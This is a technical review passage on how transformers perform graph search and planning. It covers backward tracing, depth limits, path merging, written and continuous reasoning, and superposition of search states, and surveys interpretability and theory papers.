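The vectors p_j and c_j stand for the parent and child of edge j, n stands for the current node, and W holds the trained weights. During training, the score c_jᵀ W n keeps growing when c_j and n are the same node and stays small when they differ. Eventually nearly all the attention weight falls on the edge leading into the current node, and the output is that edge's parent.

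With H back in the graph, two edges lead into C, one from B and one from H, and they receive the same score. Each gets a weight of one half, so the output is the average of the vectors for B and H, and the formula does not select either one. The transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied has more layers, which might in principle resolve such a tie, but training on trees does not reward learning to do so.

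Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a second network, with four heads per layer, on graphs where several paths can connect the start to the goal. Some heads in its first three layers behaved much like those in the tree network, attending to edges one step and then two steps before the goal. Elsewhere, edges attended both to the edges leading into them and to those leading out of them, which suggests that the network also looks ahead. They noted that it would have to keep track of several paths at once. Their only evidence for this network is its attention patterns, which do not show how it chooses a path.

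### The easy direction

The shape of a tree also makes backward tracing more efficient than forward search. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, worked this out for star graphs, in which k branches, each m edges long, run outward from a center and the goal lies at the end of one branch. A forward search either follows all k branches at once for m steps or tries them one after another, which can take around k × m steps. Tracing back from the goal takes m steps and involves only one node at a time.

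They also trained transformers with eight layers and one head per layer to name the first node on the right branch. To find out which method the networks had learned, they measured the share of the final position's attention to edges that fell on the right branch. If attention were spread evenly over k branches, this share would be 1/k. With three to five branches of three edges each, the networks solved the task and the share was well above 1/k. With branches of four edges, the networks failed and the share stayed close to 1/k.

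With only two branches, the share stayed near one half even when the network succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a network can follow one branch forward and, if the goal isn't there, choose the other by elimination. So the sign of backward tracing disappears in the one case where searching forward takes about as little work. The measure is indirect, since any method that had already identified the right branch might attend to it more. But attention maps from the solved cases with more branches also showed a clear backward order.

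Researchers disagree on whether tracing back along a single path is planning. Sheshadri and colleagues count any iterative procedure for deciding which action to take to reach a goal as planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, used star graphs too, but trained networks to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. They expected this to remove the need for planning, because only one path leaves the goal and each new node is the next one toward the start. The tree network's task is harder because it must finish the climb before it writes its first node, which takes more computation in one forward pass but adds no choices between paths.

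Yang and colleagues also studied writing the path from root to goal, which they say requires tracing the path backward first. Their one-layer network needs two heads for this. One looks up the next node, and the other tracks the stage, switching from tracing backward to writing forward when the trace reaches the root. They proved that gradient descent can train both heads to do this, and that the result generalizes to trees the network has not seen.

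The proof does not show that a network would find the backward method by itself, because the training answers contain the whole path from goal to root, followed by the path from root to goal. The backward path is also not required, since a network could follow all the branches forward at once. The experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues is stronger evidence that a network can find the backward method by itself, because their training answers ran only from root to goal and the network still learned to climb from the goal.

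### Which kinds of backward planning the network shows

There is strong evidence for flow from the goal on paths of up to five edges, with the edges in the order that Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed. The network copies in the goal, then each layer uses the previous layer's node to find the next, and interventions support both steps. Goal-first readability also holds, since C arrives before B and B before A. Here the order reflects how the network finds the path, because the swaps tested what each head contributes.

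The network conditions on a later output only in a trivial sense. G is the last node it writes, and changing G can change the first node, but the prompt supplies G, so any network that solves the task would pass this test. There is no evidence for regression in the full sense, because each node in a tree has only one way in. On longer paths, the flow of information from the goal is only part of the computation, because the registers start computing before the goal is available to them.

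## How fixed depth limits the number of backward steps

The six-layer tree network can climb at most five edges from its goal, because each step needs the result of the previous one and so takes its own layer. Any network with a fixed number of layers has a limit of this kind. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a forward pass as a shallow circuit. A position's activations in one layer depend only on activations in the layer below, so information can make at most L moves in a network with L layers. A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but does not raise this limit.

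A search can still cover more than L links, because some ways of searching add more than one link per layer.

### Linear and doubling reach

Backward chaining looks up one more link in each round. If it has covered r links so far, the next round takes it to r + 1. Path merging joins two stretches of length r end to end, which takes it from r to 2r. Chaining starts at the goal with r = 0, and merging starts with the edges in the prompt, so with r = 1. After k rounds,

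chaining covers r = k links, and merging covers r = 2^k links

Five rounds therefore reach 5 links by chaining and 32 by merging. Ten rounds reach 10 and 1,024.

In a graph with branches, merging has to work on sets of nodes. Let R_r(v) be the set of nodes that v can reach in at most r links, counting v itself. One merge gives

R_2r(v) = the union of R_r(u) over all u in R_r(v)

This takes every node within r links of v and adds every node within r links of those nodes. On the nine-node graph, the sets grow as follows, omitting the node itself and the rows for E, F and G.

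| Node | At the start (1 link) | After one merge (2 links) | After two merges (4 links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | A, D | A, B, D, E | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |
| A | B | B, C | B, C, G |
| B | C | C, G | C, G |
| C | G | G | G |
| D | E | E, F | E, F |
| H | C | C, G | C, G |

S's set gains G at the second merge, which adds B's set. B's set has contained G since the first merge. To choose a move, the network also has to compare the sets of A and D. A's set also gains G at the second merge, but D's never does, so A is the right first step.

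Doubling depends on attention, which can connect any two positions in the input. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) contrast this with graph neural networks, which pass messages only along the edges of a graph and so reach L links in L layers. A convolutional network on a game board has the same linear rate, unless an extra component connects distant squares.

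### Search at every node without a frontier

A classical search keeps a frontier and expands its entries in some order. Path merging needs neither a frontier nor an order, because every node's set grows in every round, including the sets of E and H, which are irrelevant to the route from S to G.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give an exact construction for a transformer. One group of positions stands for all pairs of nodes and another for all triples. If B(i, j) means that a path of at most r links leads from i to j, each round computes

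C(i, k, j) = B(i, k) and B(k, j)

new B(i, j) = C(i, k, j) for at least one k

The new B covers paths of up to 2r links. For the nine-node graph, this takes 81 pairs and 729 triples, while forward search from S visits only eight nodes. The transformer does far more work, but it does it in parallel, so the extra work requires more positions rather than more layers.

Unlike regression, merging also involves no choices. If a network stores the set of nodes that can reach C, that set includes both B and H, and no later merge removes either.

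### Forward and backward sets

The table above lists the nodes that each node can reach. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* points out that a network could instead store, for each node, the nodes that can reach it. G's set would then contain C at the start, gain B and H after one merge, and gain A and S after the second.

A single matrix can represent both the forward and backward versions. Let M_ij be 1 if node i reaches node j within r links, and 0 otherwise. Row i is the forward set of i, and column j is the backward set of j. Squaring the matrix and replacing every positive number with 1 performs one merge, which updates all the rows and columns together. "A's forward set contains G" and "G's backward set contains A" both mean that M_AG is 1, and that entry becomes 1 at the second merge in either version.

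A correct first move therefore doesn't show which kind of set the network stores, and neither does the layer at which the answer becomes available. Researchers have to find out whether the set is stored at A's position or at G's. Even a set at G's position would not show that the network works backward from its goal, since every node would have such a set, whichever one the prompt named as the goal.

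### What constant depth rules out

Complexity theorists study the limits of depth with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of threshold gates can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1.

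*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. The proof assumes that every number in the network has on the order of log n bits when the input has n tokens. That is enough bits to identify any position in the input but too few to store a long input in one vector, so the network has to spread its work over many positions.

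Deciding whether a path connects two nodes is probably not in TC0. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes this as a common conjecture, even for graphs with two-way edges. If the conjecture is right, no fixed-depth transformer can decide connectivity for graphs of every size in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal also list AI planning among the problems such a transformer cannot solve perfectly.

These results concern exact answers on inputs that grow without bound. They don't settle whether a particular network can handle, for instance, every graph of up to 40 nodes, and they don't cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

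### How much depth is enough

The obstacle disappears if depth can grow with the logarithm of the graph's size. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 construction uses 17 layers to prepare the input, a two-layer block that repeats log₂ n times (rounded up) for a graph of n nodes, and one final layer to read the answer. A graph of 128 nodes needs 17 + 2 × 7 + 1 = 32 layers, which is the depth of some small language models. With 80 layers, the limit is about 2.1 billion nodes. However, the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space, or about two million for the 128-node graph. It proves that suitable weights exist, but it probably doesn't describe any trained network.

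Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky reached a similar result in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) by comparing transformers with a model of distributed computing in which many machines with small memories repeatedly compute separately and then exchange messages. A transformer can simulate each round of messages with about one layer, so it can also run known algorithms for these machines. Those algorithms imply that depth proportional to log D is enough to find which nodes of a graph are connected, where D is the greatest distance between any two connected nodes.

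The comparison also works in the other direction. Researchers in distributed computing conjecture that distinguishing one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes requires a number of rounds at least proportional to log N. If so, a transformer of limited width needs depth at least proportional to log D. A different method could then improve on doubling only by a constant factor.

Ye and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer whose reach triples with each layer on graphs with two-way edges. Suppose each node's set contains the nodes within r links of it. Node i can attend to node j whenever their sets share a member, which can happen when i and j are up to 2r links apart. Node i then copies j's set, which extends r links further. After L layers the reach is 3^L links, or 243 for five layers. They proved that no nonnegative weights allow the model to handle all graphs with distances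 beyond this.

### Doubling in trained networks

Even if such weights exist, training may not find them. Sanford and colleagues tested whether it does with a task that, like the tree climb, follows a chain without branches. The network receives a string of letters, finds the last earlier occurrence of the current letter, and reads the letter after it. It then repeats this from the position it just read, for k lookups in all. In the string "baebcabebdea", the final a leads to b on the first lookup and to c on the second.

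They proved that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, and trained transformers with two to six layers on values of k up to 16. A four-layer network did well up to k = 4, a five-layer network up to k = 8 and a six-layer network up to k = 16, which closely matches the formula. The attention patterns also matched the intermediate lookups in the construction. The six-layer network followed a chain of 16 links, while the climb in the six-layer tree network covers five, and the tree network merges paths only as a supplement.

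### Shortcuts through long computations

Progression can skip steps as well. A planner that works forward computes each state from the state before it, which seems to require one layer per action. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, showed that it often requires far fewer. They studied automata, systems with a fixed number of states that move from one state to the next according to a rule,

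q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

where q_t is the state after step t and σ_t is the input at that step. In planning terms, the inputs are actions.

A network can process T actions in about log T layers by combining the actions before applying them to the starting state. It first computes what each pair of neighboring actions does to every possible state, then what each group of four does, and so on. A light switch needs only one layer, since attention can count the toggles and the rest of the layer can check whether the count is odd. Two layers are enough for a robot that moves left or right in a corridor with a wall at each end, regardless of the corridor's length or the number of moves.

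Liu and colleagues proved that a large class of automata have shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with sequence length. The exceptions include a system that tracks every possible rearrangement of five objects, for which constant depth would overturn a widely held conjecture about circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a task of this harder kind, and found that the required depth grew logarithmically with sequence length, by about 4.8 layers per doubling.

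Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training produced shortcuts for a wide range of automata. The shortcuts were brittle, and the networks often failed on sequences longer than those in training. A probe for intermediate states will also find little in a network that uses a shortcut, because the activations may represent "two moves to the right" without representing where the robot is after either move. Subgoals could be missing from a learned planner's activations in the same way.

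Depth can therefore rule out link-by-link chaining, at least when the prompt supplies the links and each layer looks up one. A six-layer network that outputs the right first step on a 20-link path in a single forward pass must have found that step another way. It may have merged stretches of path, found a shortcut, or relied on a rule of thumb that happens to work on such graphs. On a four-link path, the layer count rules out neither chaining nor any of these alternatives.

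### A network that merges paths

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (December 2024) reports the main experiment on whether training produces path merging. The researchers trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Given a graph, a start and a goal, the network had to name the next node on a path to the goal.

They measured the difficulty of each problem by its lookahead, which is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest other branch from the start, whichever is shorter. The other branches matter because a network can also find the answer by ruling them all out. On the nine-node graph the two lengths are 4 and 3, so the lookahead is 3. Distance alone would be a poor measure because on a plain chain the first step is obvious however far away the goal is. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) gives this example and also uses lookahead.

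Randomly generated graphs mostly have a lookahead of 1 or 2. A network trained on them did badly on problems with a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some. The researchers therefore designed a balanced distribution, in which every lookahead is equally common and simple heuristics don't help. A six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained on 883 million examples of up to 41 nodes, then performed almost perfectly on balanced, random and star-shaped graphs.

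To find out how it did so, they reconstructed the network's computation separately for each problem:

1. They changed each attention weight in the last layer, first to zero and then to a large value. If the score of the network's answer fell by more than a set amount, they marked that attention operation as important.
2. They did the same in the earlier layers, where an operation also counted as important if it changed the important operations of the last layer.
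3. For each important operation, they replaced node names in the prompt or erased position information, and checked whether the match between query and key changed. This showed which parts of the prompt the operation relied on.
4. Starting from the first layer, they connected the operations they could explain in this way, and discarded any with no route to the output.

A problem counted as explained by path merging if, for every node on the path, an unbroken series of merges led from the node's own token in the first layer to the output position in the last layer. Almost all of the 2,000 problems met this criterion in the trained networks, and the method did not find the algorithm in an untrained network.

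The researchers could trace the operations without assuming an algorithm, but they used one to classify the results. They kept operations that merged paths or copied from nodes connected to the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network merges paths, but weaker evidence that it does nothing else. The researchers accept that the network may use other algorithms or heuristics on some problems.

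Many of the network's merges were also not maximal, meaning that they did not join the largest sets available at that layer. Training did not require larger merges, because the network had more layers than it needed for the graphs that fit in its input. This may explain why another network, trained on lookaheads of up to 12, managed 13 and 14 but nothing beyond. With maximal merges, a network needs four rounds to cover 12 links, and those four rounds can cover up to 16. The doubling rate is therefore an upper limit on path merging, and a trained network may fall well short of it.

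### Larger graphs and later training methods

In the 2024 experiments, the researchers trained eight-layer networks from 14 random initializations for each graph size. The share of networks that learned the task fell as the graphs grew, almost to zero on the largest. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, the researchers found no clear relation between a network's size and the amount of training it needed. Letting the network write out a depth-first search, backing up at dead ends, didn't solve the problem either. Three layers were enough to learn this task, but it too became harder as the graphs grew. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not give transformers a robust ability to search.

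That conclusion is based on small networks and the training methods of late 2024. The paper suggested that a curriculum, which starts with easy problems, might do better. Several later results support the idea that training data matters as much as the architecture.

Ye and colleagues began with a similar failure. Their two-layer transformers learned to tell which nodes were connected in random graphs of 20 nodes, but scored almost zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten. The greatest distance in such a chain is nine links, which two layers can just cover if each triples the reach. So the transformers were deep enough, but they had instead learned to predict that two nodes are connected if both have many edges.

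Ye and colleagues traced this to the training data. Training on pairs of nodes too far apart for the network to connect pushes it toward counting edges, because it has no better method for them, while training on pairs within reach pushes it toward the correct algorithm. When they removed graphs with distances greater than 3^L from the training data, both their simplified transformer and a standard one learned to connect nodes correctly. The fix may not fully work on the 2024 task, which used one-way edges and asked for a step on the path, but the result shows that a failure to learn search need not come from the architecture.

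A curriculum can also teach a network to search step by step. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a network trained first on trees of depth 1 and then on trees of depth 2. After the first stage, the network fails on deeper trees because it doesn't reliably move back up when it has tried all of a node's children. The second stage teaches it this move, and the resulting depth-first search also works on deeper trees.

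*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) extended this kind of result to directed graphs, where the search must remember which nodes it has visited because of cycles and dead ends. In their two-layer network, the text written so far serves as that memory. One attention head raises the scores of the current node's children and cancels the scores of any already in the text. Another finds the node to return to and gives it a lower score, so the network backs up only when no unvisited child remains. This is classical forward search, with the written text replacing the planner's record.

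They also showed what additional layers could contribute. A network with k layers can check, before each move, which children lead to the goal within a total distance of

1 + 2^(k−3)

links. Three layers go to setting up the sets and choosing the move, and each of the others doubles the reach. Six layers therefore look 9 links ahead, and eight look 33. Knowing that a child leads to the goal within this distance doesn't tell the network which child is closest.

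Ma and Sojoudi proved that training produces the two-layer search, but not the deeper look-ahead. Their proof fixes the first layer in advance and uses a carefully chosen curriculum of one small graph with its nodes relabeled in every possible way. The trained network nevertheless generalizes to other graphs, and its errors on 300 random graphs of 16 nodes fell at the predicted rates. The pessimism of 2024 therefore no longer holds for search in general, though nobody has shown that ordinary training on a broad mix of large graphs would succeed.

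### Written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning is not limited to the depth of a single forward pass. If it writes T tokens, information can go through T passes in sequence. Some models get a similar effect by feeding activation vectors back into the network instead of words.

The number of written steps has to grow with the problem. A constant number of forward passes is still a shallow circuit, as He and colleagues proved, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that even log n written steps leave a transformer within TC0. For connectivity, log n rounds of merging are enough, so extra layers are more efficient than extra written steps. For the letter-lookup task, Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens to make k lookups, unless it is very wide.

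He and colleagues tested how much depends on the written steps by erasing them. They trained four-layer transformers to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements. When the network could write the running result after each one, it solved problems of every length. Without that text, its accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Networks trained to answer directly did well only on short sequences, although those with more layers could handle longer ones.

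They also tried this with public reasoning models on two mathematics benchmarks. Erasing the reasoning reduced accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This shows that the models rely on the text, but not that the problems require it, since nobody knows how well a single forward pass could do on these benchmarks. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, while shuffling individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing all the reasoning.

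If a model reasons in writing, researchers looking for backward planning have to examine the text as well as the forward passes. When asked for a route through the nine-node graph, such a model might write G, C, B, A, S and then reverse the list. Each forward pass would need to find only one predecessor, so an analysis of any one pass would miss most of the procedure. The written order is not conclusive either, because the theorems by He and colleagues apply whether or not the text faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

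### Repeated layers

Recurrent networks add depth by running the same layers again. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that the number of algorithm steps performed in each round can vary even within one network, so six rounds do not necessarily trace six links.

Wu and colleagues trained transformers to follow eight links in graphs where every node has exactly one successor. One network repeated a two-layer block eight times and another did so six times, and training scored only their final answers. The researchers then applied each network's output step after every round to see which node it produced. In the eight-round network, the answer mostly advanced one node per round on some problems and two on others. The six-round network had fewer rounds than links to follow, and its answer advanced at an irregular pace. Both networks tended to stay at the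 right answer when run for extra rounds.

An early readout may not match what the network has computed internally, so Wu and colleagues also intervened. They took the six-round network after its last round, applied a trained linear map to its activations, and ran one more round with the original weights. The map treated each position separately, so it could not look up edges by itself. With one map, the network advanced by exactly one node in 99.6% of cases, up from 48.2% without it. With a different map, it advanced by two nodes in 98.2%. Copying only the attention patterns from a run with the first map into a run without it reproduced part of the effect.

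The same weights can therefore compute one backward step or two in a round, depending on the activations they receive. If probes on a recurrent agent show a plan growing back from the goal by one square per round, that pace is a property of the trained agent, and researchers cannot infer it from the number of rounds.

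## Holding many subgoals in one vector

A plan is simplest to follow round by round, as Wu and colleagues did, when the activations represent one node at a time. But a single vector can represent several nodes, each with its own weight. A network that works this way could keep both B and H as ways to reach C without storing them in a list, and a researcher who looked for a single current subgoal would get a misleading result.

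### Two meanings of superposition

Superposition of search states means that a network stores several states or subgoals in one activation vector, as a weighted sum of their directions. Suppose the directions for B and H are u_B and u_H, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. An equal mixture, scaled to length 1, is

x = (u_B + u_H) / √2

The inner product of x with u_B (multiply the matching numbers and add the results) measures how much of B the vector contains:

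x · u_B = (1 + 0) / √2 ≈ 0.71

H also scores 0.71, and a node scores 0 if its direction is at right angles to both. In an equal mixture of k nodes, each scores 1/√k, which is 0.5 for four nodes and 0.35 for eight.

"Superposition" has an older meaning in research on neural networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the word for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. A 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 directions at right angles to each other, so a network that represents a thousand features in it must let some of them overlap. Reading one feature then picks up interference from others. The interference between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.09 for 128 dimensions.

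A network can have either kind of superposition without the other. It could give every node its own dimension and still mix several nodes in one vector, or it could pack a thousand nodes into 128 dimensions and hold only one at a time. Having both makes the vector harder to read. With random directions in 128 dimensions, the members of an eight-node mixture score about 0.35 on average. Most other nodes score close to 0, but the highest of a thousand others would usually reach about 0.3, and some of the eight would score less than that.

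*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a non-linear decoder can suppress interference when few features are active. A single linear map that reads back every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. A linear probe might therefore fail to decode a mixture of many features that the network's later layers can still use.

### Continuous thoughts

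An ordinary language model has to choose a token at the end of each forward pass. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (chain of continuous thought), which skips this choice and feeds the network's last hidden state back in as the next input. During training, these hidden states, called continuous thoughts, gradually replace the written reasoning steps. Hao and colleagues reported that one continuous thought can encode several alternative next steps, so the model can search breadth-first instead of committing to one path.

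Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can search like this. The prompt lists the edges of a graph, two candidate destinations and a start, and the network has to say which candidate the start can reach. Their construction works as follows:

1. The first layer copies the source and target of each edge into a single position.
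2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose source it contains, and adds the targets of those edges to the mixture.
3. A filter removes weak components and gives the remaining ones equal weight.

If V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × the sum of u_v over all v in V_c

On the nine-node graph, with S as the start, the thoughts contain the following nodes.

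| Thought | Nodes in the mixture | Inner product with each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 |
| 1 | S, A, D | 0.58 |
| 2 | S, A, D, B, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | S, A, D, B, E, C, F | 0.38 |
| 4 | S, A, D, B, E, C, F, G | 0.35 |

If the two candidates are G and H, the network compares each with the last thought. G scores 0.35 and H scores 0, so the network answers G.

The number of continuous thoughts needs to match only the greatest distance in the graph. For written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the best result Zhu and colleagues knew of took a number of steps proportional to n² for a graph with n nodes. They had no proof that written reasoning needs more steps than continuous thoughts. The construction also needs wide vectors to achieve its speed, because every node has its own direction. It uses superposition of search states, but not superposition in the older sense.

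This search runs forward from the start, so H never enters the mixture. A backward version would match edges by their targets and add their sources. Starting from G, it would add C first, then B and H together. Mixing nodes in one vector works equally well in both directions, so we can't infer which way a network searches from finding a mixture.

### A frontier made of weights

In the construction, nodes that the search has already expanded have the same weight as new ones, so a thought by itself doesn't mark the frontier. In the network that Zhu and colleagues trained, it does. The network had two layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and was trained from scratch on problems that take three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them. Among networks that wrote out their reasoning, one of the same size solved about 75% and one with 12 layers solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

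They took the inner product of each thought with every node's vector. Unreachable nodes scored lowest. Reachable nodes scored higher, and among these the frontier nodes, which after i thoughts are exactly i steps from the start, scored higher still. The optimal nodes, those on the path to the right destination, scored highest. The second layer's attention to edges, added up over its heads, shows a similar order:

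| Source of the edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Reachable and on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the frontier and on the optimal path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The network therefore represents a frontier as a pattern of weights, not as a list of entries to expand in turn. The pattern becomes more uneven with each step, as the weights on the optimal edges grow relative to the others.

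Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network gives more weight to optimal nodes because each training problem came with one correct path. But a second network, which they trained on randomly chosen frontier nodes instead, weighted nodes similarly. The training signal also doesn't explain how a network identifies the optimal nodes. It might use the two destinations, which appear in the prompt before the first thought, or regularities in the node labels. In a follow-up paper, the researchers shuffled the labels to avoid bias from such regularities. If the destinations do affect the weights, the search uses information about the goal but still runs forward.

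### How training produces a mixture

It is not obvious why a network trained on one path per problem would keep any others. The follow-up, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, traces this to one number, μ, which sets how strongly a thought attends to edges that leave the nodes it contains. In their simplified network, the weight of node v in the next thought is

β_v = λ_v + μ × (the sum of λ_u over all nodes u with an edge to v)

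where λ is a node's weight in the current thought, or 0 if the thought doesn't contain it.

Suppose the current thought holds A and D with equal weight λ. Both have an edge to a node X, but only A has an edge to B, and the training path goes through B. X gains 2μλ and B gains μλ. Raising μ from zero helps at first because it lifts B above the nodes that no edge reaches, but raising it too far hurts because it also widens X's lead over B. Training therefore settles on a moderate μ, and the next thought holds both X and B.

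The proof applies when some other node has more incoming edges from the current mixture than the correct node does. Otherwise μ keeps growing. The proof also assumes simplified attention and a first layer that already copies edges correctly. In a standard two-layer network, the gap between the attention scores of frontier edges and other edges, used as a stand-in for μ, rose and then leveled off after about 125 passes through the training data. When the network had been trained to produce only two thoughts, it still favored frontier edges at the third and fourth.

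A mixture can also form without a bounded μ, when training rewards every reachable node and so rewards a mixture directly. In that case, the theory predicts that μ will grow without limit, and in the experiment it did keep rising.

### Where the mixture disappears

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for mixtures in three settings and found a network using them in only one.

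They first tested Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training. In place of each written reasoning token, it feeds an ordinary language model a probability-weighted average of the likely tokens' vectors. At regular intervals, the researchers replaced this mixture with the most likely token's vector. This hardly changed the activations in QwQ-32B. The cosine similarity between activations with and without the replacement averaged 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. Most mixtures already consisted almost entirely of one token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about the same as a 96% to 4% split between two tokens. But even equal mixtures of up to 15 tokens collapsed toward a single token in the middle layers.

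Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blame pretraining, which rewards a model for committing to one next token. They fed equal mixtures to successive training checkpoints of another model, Pythia-1B, and found that its output was spread widely at first and narrowed gradually during training. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites a separate analysis of Soft Thinking, which found that the most likely token also dominates what follows.

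Next they fine-tuned pretrained models with Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed to require search. Statements such as "every dax is a wug" serve as edges in a graph, and the model has to decide which of two categories something belongs to. Removing every continuous thought lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point across four models, and GPT-2 scored 99% either way. When the researchers applied the model's output step to the thoughts, the final answer was the most likely output from the first thought onward. The model had apparently found the answer while reading the question, and the thoughts only repeated it.

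Two other groups found similar results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained models that could answer with or without continuous thoughts, and on ProsQA the two modes differed by at most 0.4 points. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, added noise much larger than the thoughts. On ProsQA, this made little difference to three of the four methods. The exception was a method trained to tie each thought closely to the written steps it replaces.

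Small networks trained from scratch behaved differently. In a two-layer network, the thoughts divided their weight between the correct next node and its wrong neighbors. Removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%, which is good evidence that the network uses them, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50%, so the removal probably disrupted the network in other ways too.

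Deeper networks depended less on their thoughts. Over three training runs at each depth, removing the thoughts lowered the score by an average of 65 points with two layers and 64 with four, but only 15 with eight and 17 with twelve. The twelve-layer results varied widely. Additional layers may let a network finish its search while it processes the prompt.

Width mattered more than depth. Narrowing the two-layer network's vectors from 768 numbers to 128 reduced its accuracy from 96.7% to 67.1%, even though the task used only 40 tokens, possibly because the vectors must hold more than the mixture. The construction by Zhu and colleagues stores names in three separate blocks of each vector, so 40 tokens take 120 dimensions, not counting positions.

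### How far the two sides conflict

The papers hardly conflict about small networks trained from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues largely followed the training method of Zhu and colleagues and also found mixtures that the network needs. The disagreement is about pretrained models, in which Hao and colleagues first reported breadth-first search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say their result contradicts both earlier papers, but they tested only fine-tuned models, so their result is not direct evidence about the two-layer network.

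Their result also doesn't rule out search in the fine-tuned models. GPT-2 has 12 layers and the ProsQA problems take three to six steps, so even link-by-link chaining might fit into one forward pass. The models bypass their continuous thoughts, but they may still search within their layers, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge.

Other training methods might preserve mixtures in pretrained models. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to produce thoughts that are explicit mixtures of token vectors. On arithmetic problems with several valid solutions, the thoughts contained evidence of three to four solutions on average. This is the best evidence for mixtures in fine-tuned language models, but it is indirect. Different solutions to one problem often share numbers and whole steps, so a thought that encodes one solution also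 counts as partial evidence for others. The measure also cannot show whether the model's answer depends on more than one solution.

*MUX* (2026) likewise builds mixtures into its training targets, and shows that one such thought can represent enough to carry out one step of breadth-first search. Cui and colleagues found that in existing methods a single thought can hold several candidates for a step, but that the model often drops some of them before exploring them properly, whereas a classical breadth-first search would keep them all.

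### Misreading a mixture

Suppose a network searches backward from G, and its activations hold subgoal B with weight 0.8 and subgoal H with weight 0.6. A probe that can output only one subgoal will output B. A researcher might conclude that the network has made the kind of choice regression requires, picking B over H, even though its activations still hold both. Separate yes-or-no probes for B and H could detect both.

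Now suppose the weights in the next layer are 0.6 for B and 0.8 for H. The probe's output switches from B to H, which a reader could mistake for backtracking. To backtrack, the network would have to follow B to a dead end and then recover H from some record. Here H was present all along, and the network may never have tested B. In a Sokoban agent, which may hold plans for several boxes at once, the weights could shift just because a different box comes next.

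A forward search can also appear to derive subgoals from the goal, if the goal only comes into play at the end. In the simplified network of *Emergence of Superposition*, the score of node v as the final answer is

score(v) = μ_A λ_v + μ_R × (1 if v is one of the two candidates, otherwise 0)

where μ_A and μ_R are learned strengths and λ_v is the node's weight in the last thought. If the candidates are G and H, then F gets only the first term and H only the second. G gets both and wins. The candidates play no part in building the mixture, and only select from it.

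The same could happen to an intermediate node. After two steps forward from S, the mixture contains B and E with equal weight. If the network then compares them with a stored set of nodes that lead to G, it can strengthen B and suppress E. A single-answer probe would reliably output B only after the network had used the goal, and changing the goal to F would make the probe output E instead. It would look as though the network had worked backward from the goal to B, even though the forward search had already found both nodes.

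The only demonstrated misreading of a mixture concerns the final answer. Hao and colleagues took the probabilities that a thought gives to different nodes as signs of a search along several paths. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the thoughts of a fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA in a similar way and found that the final answer already dominated the first thought. They also found that the model did equally well without any thoughts.

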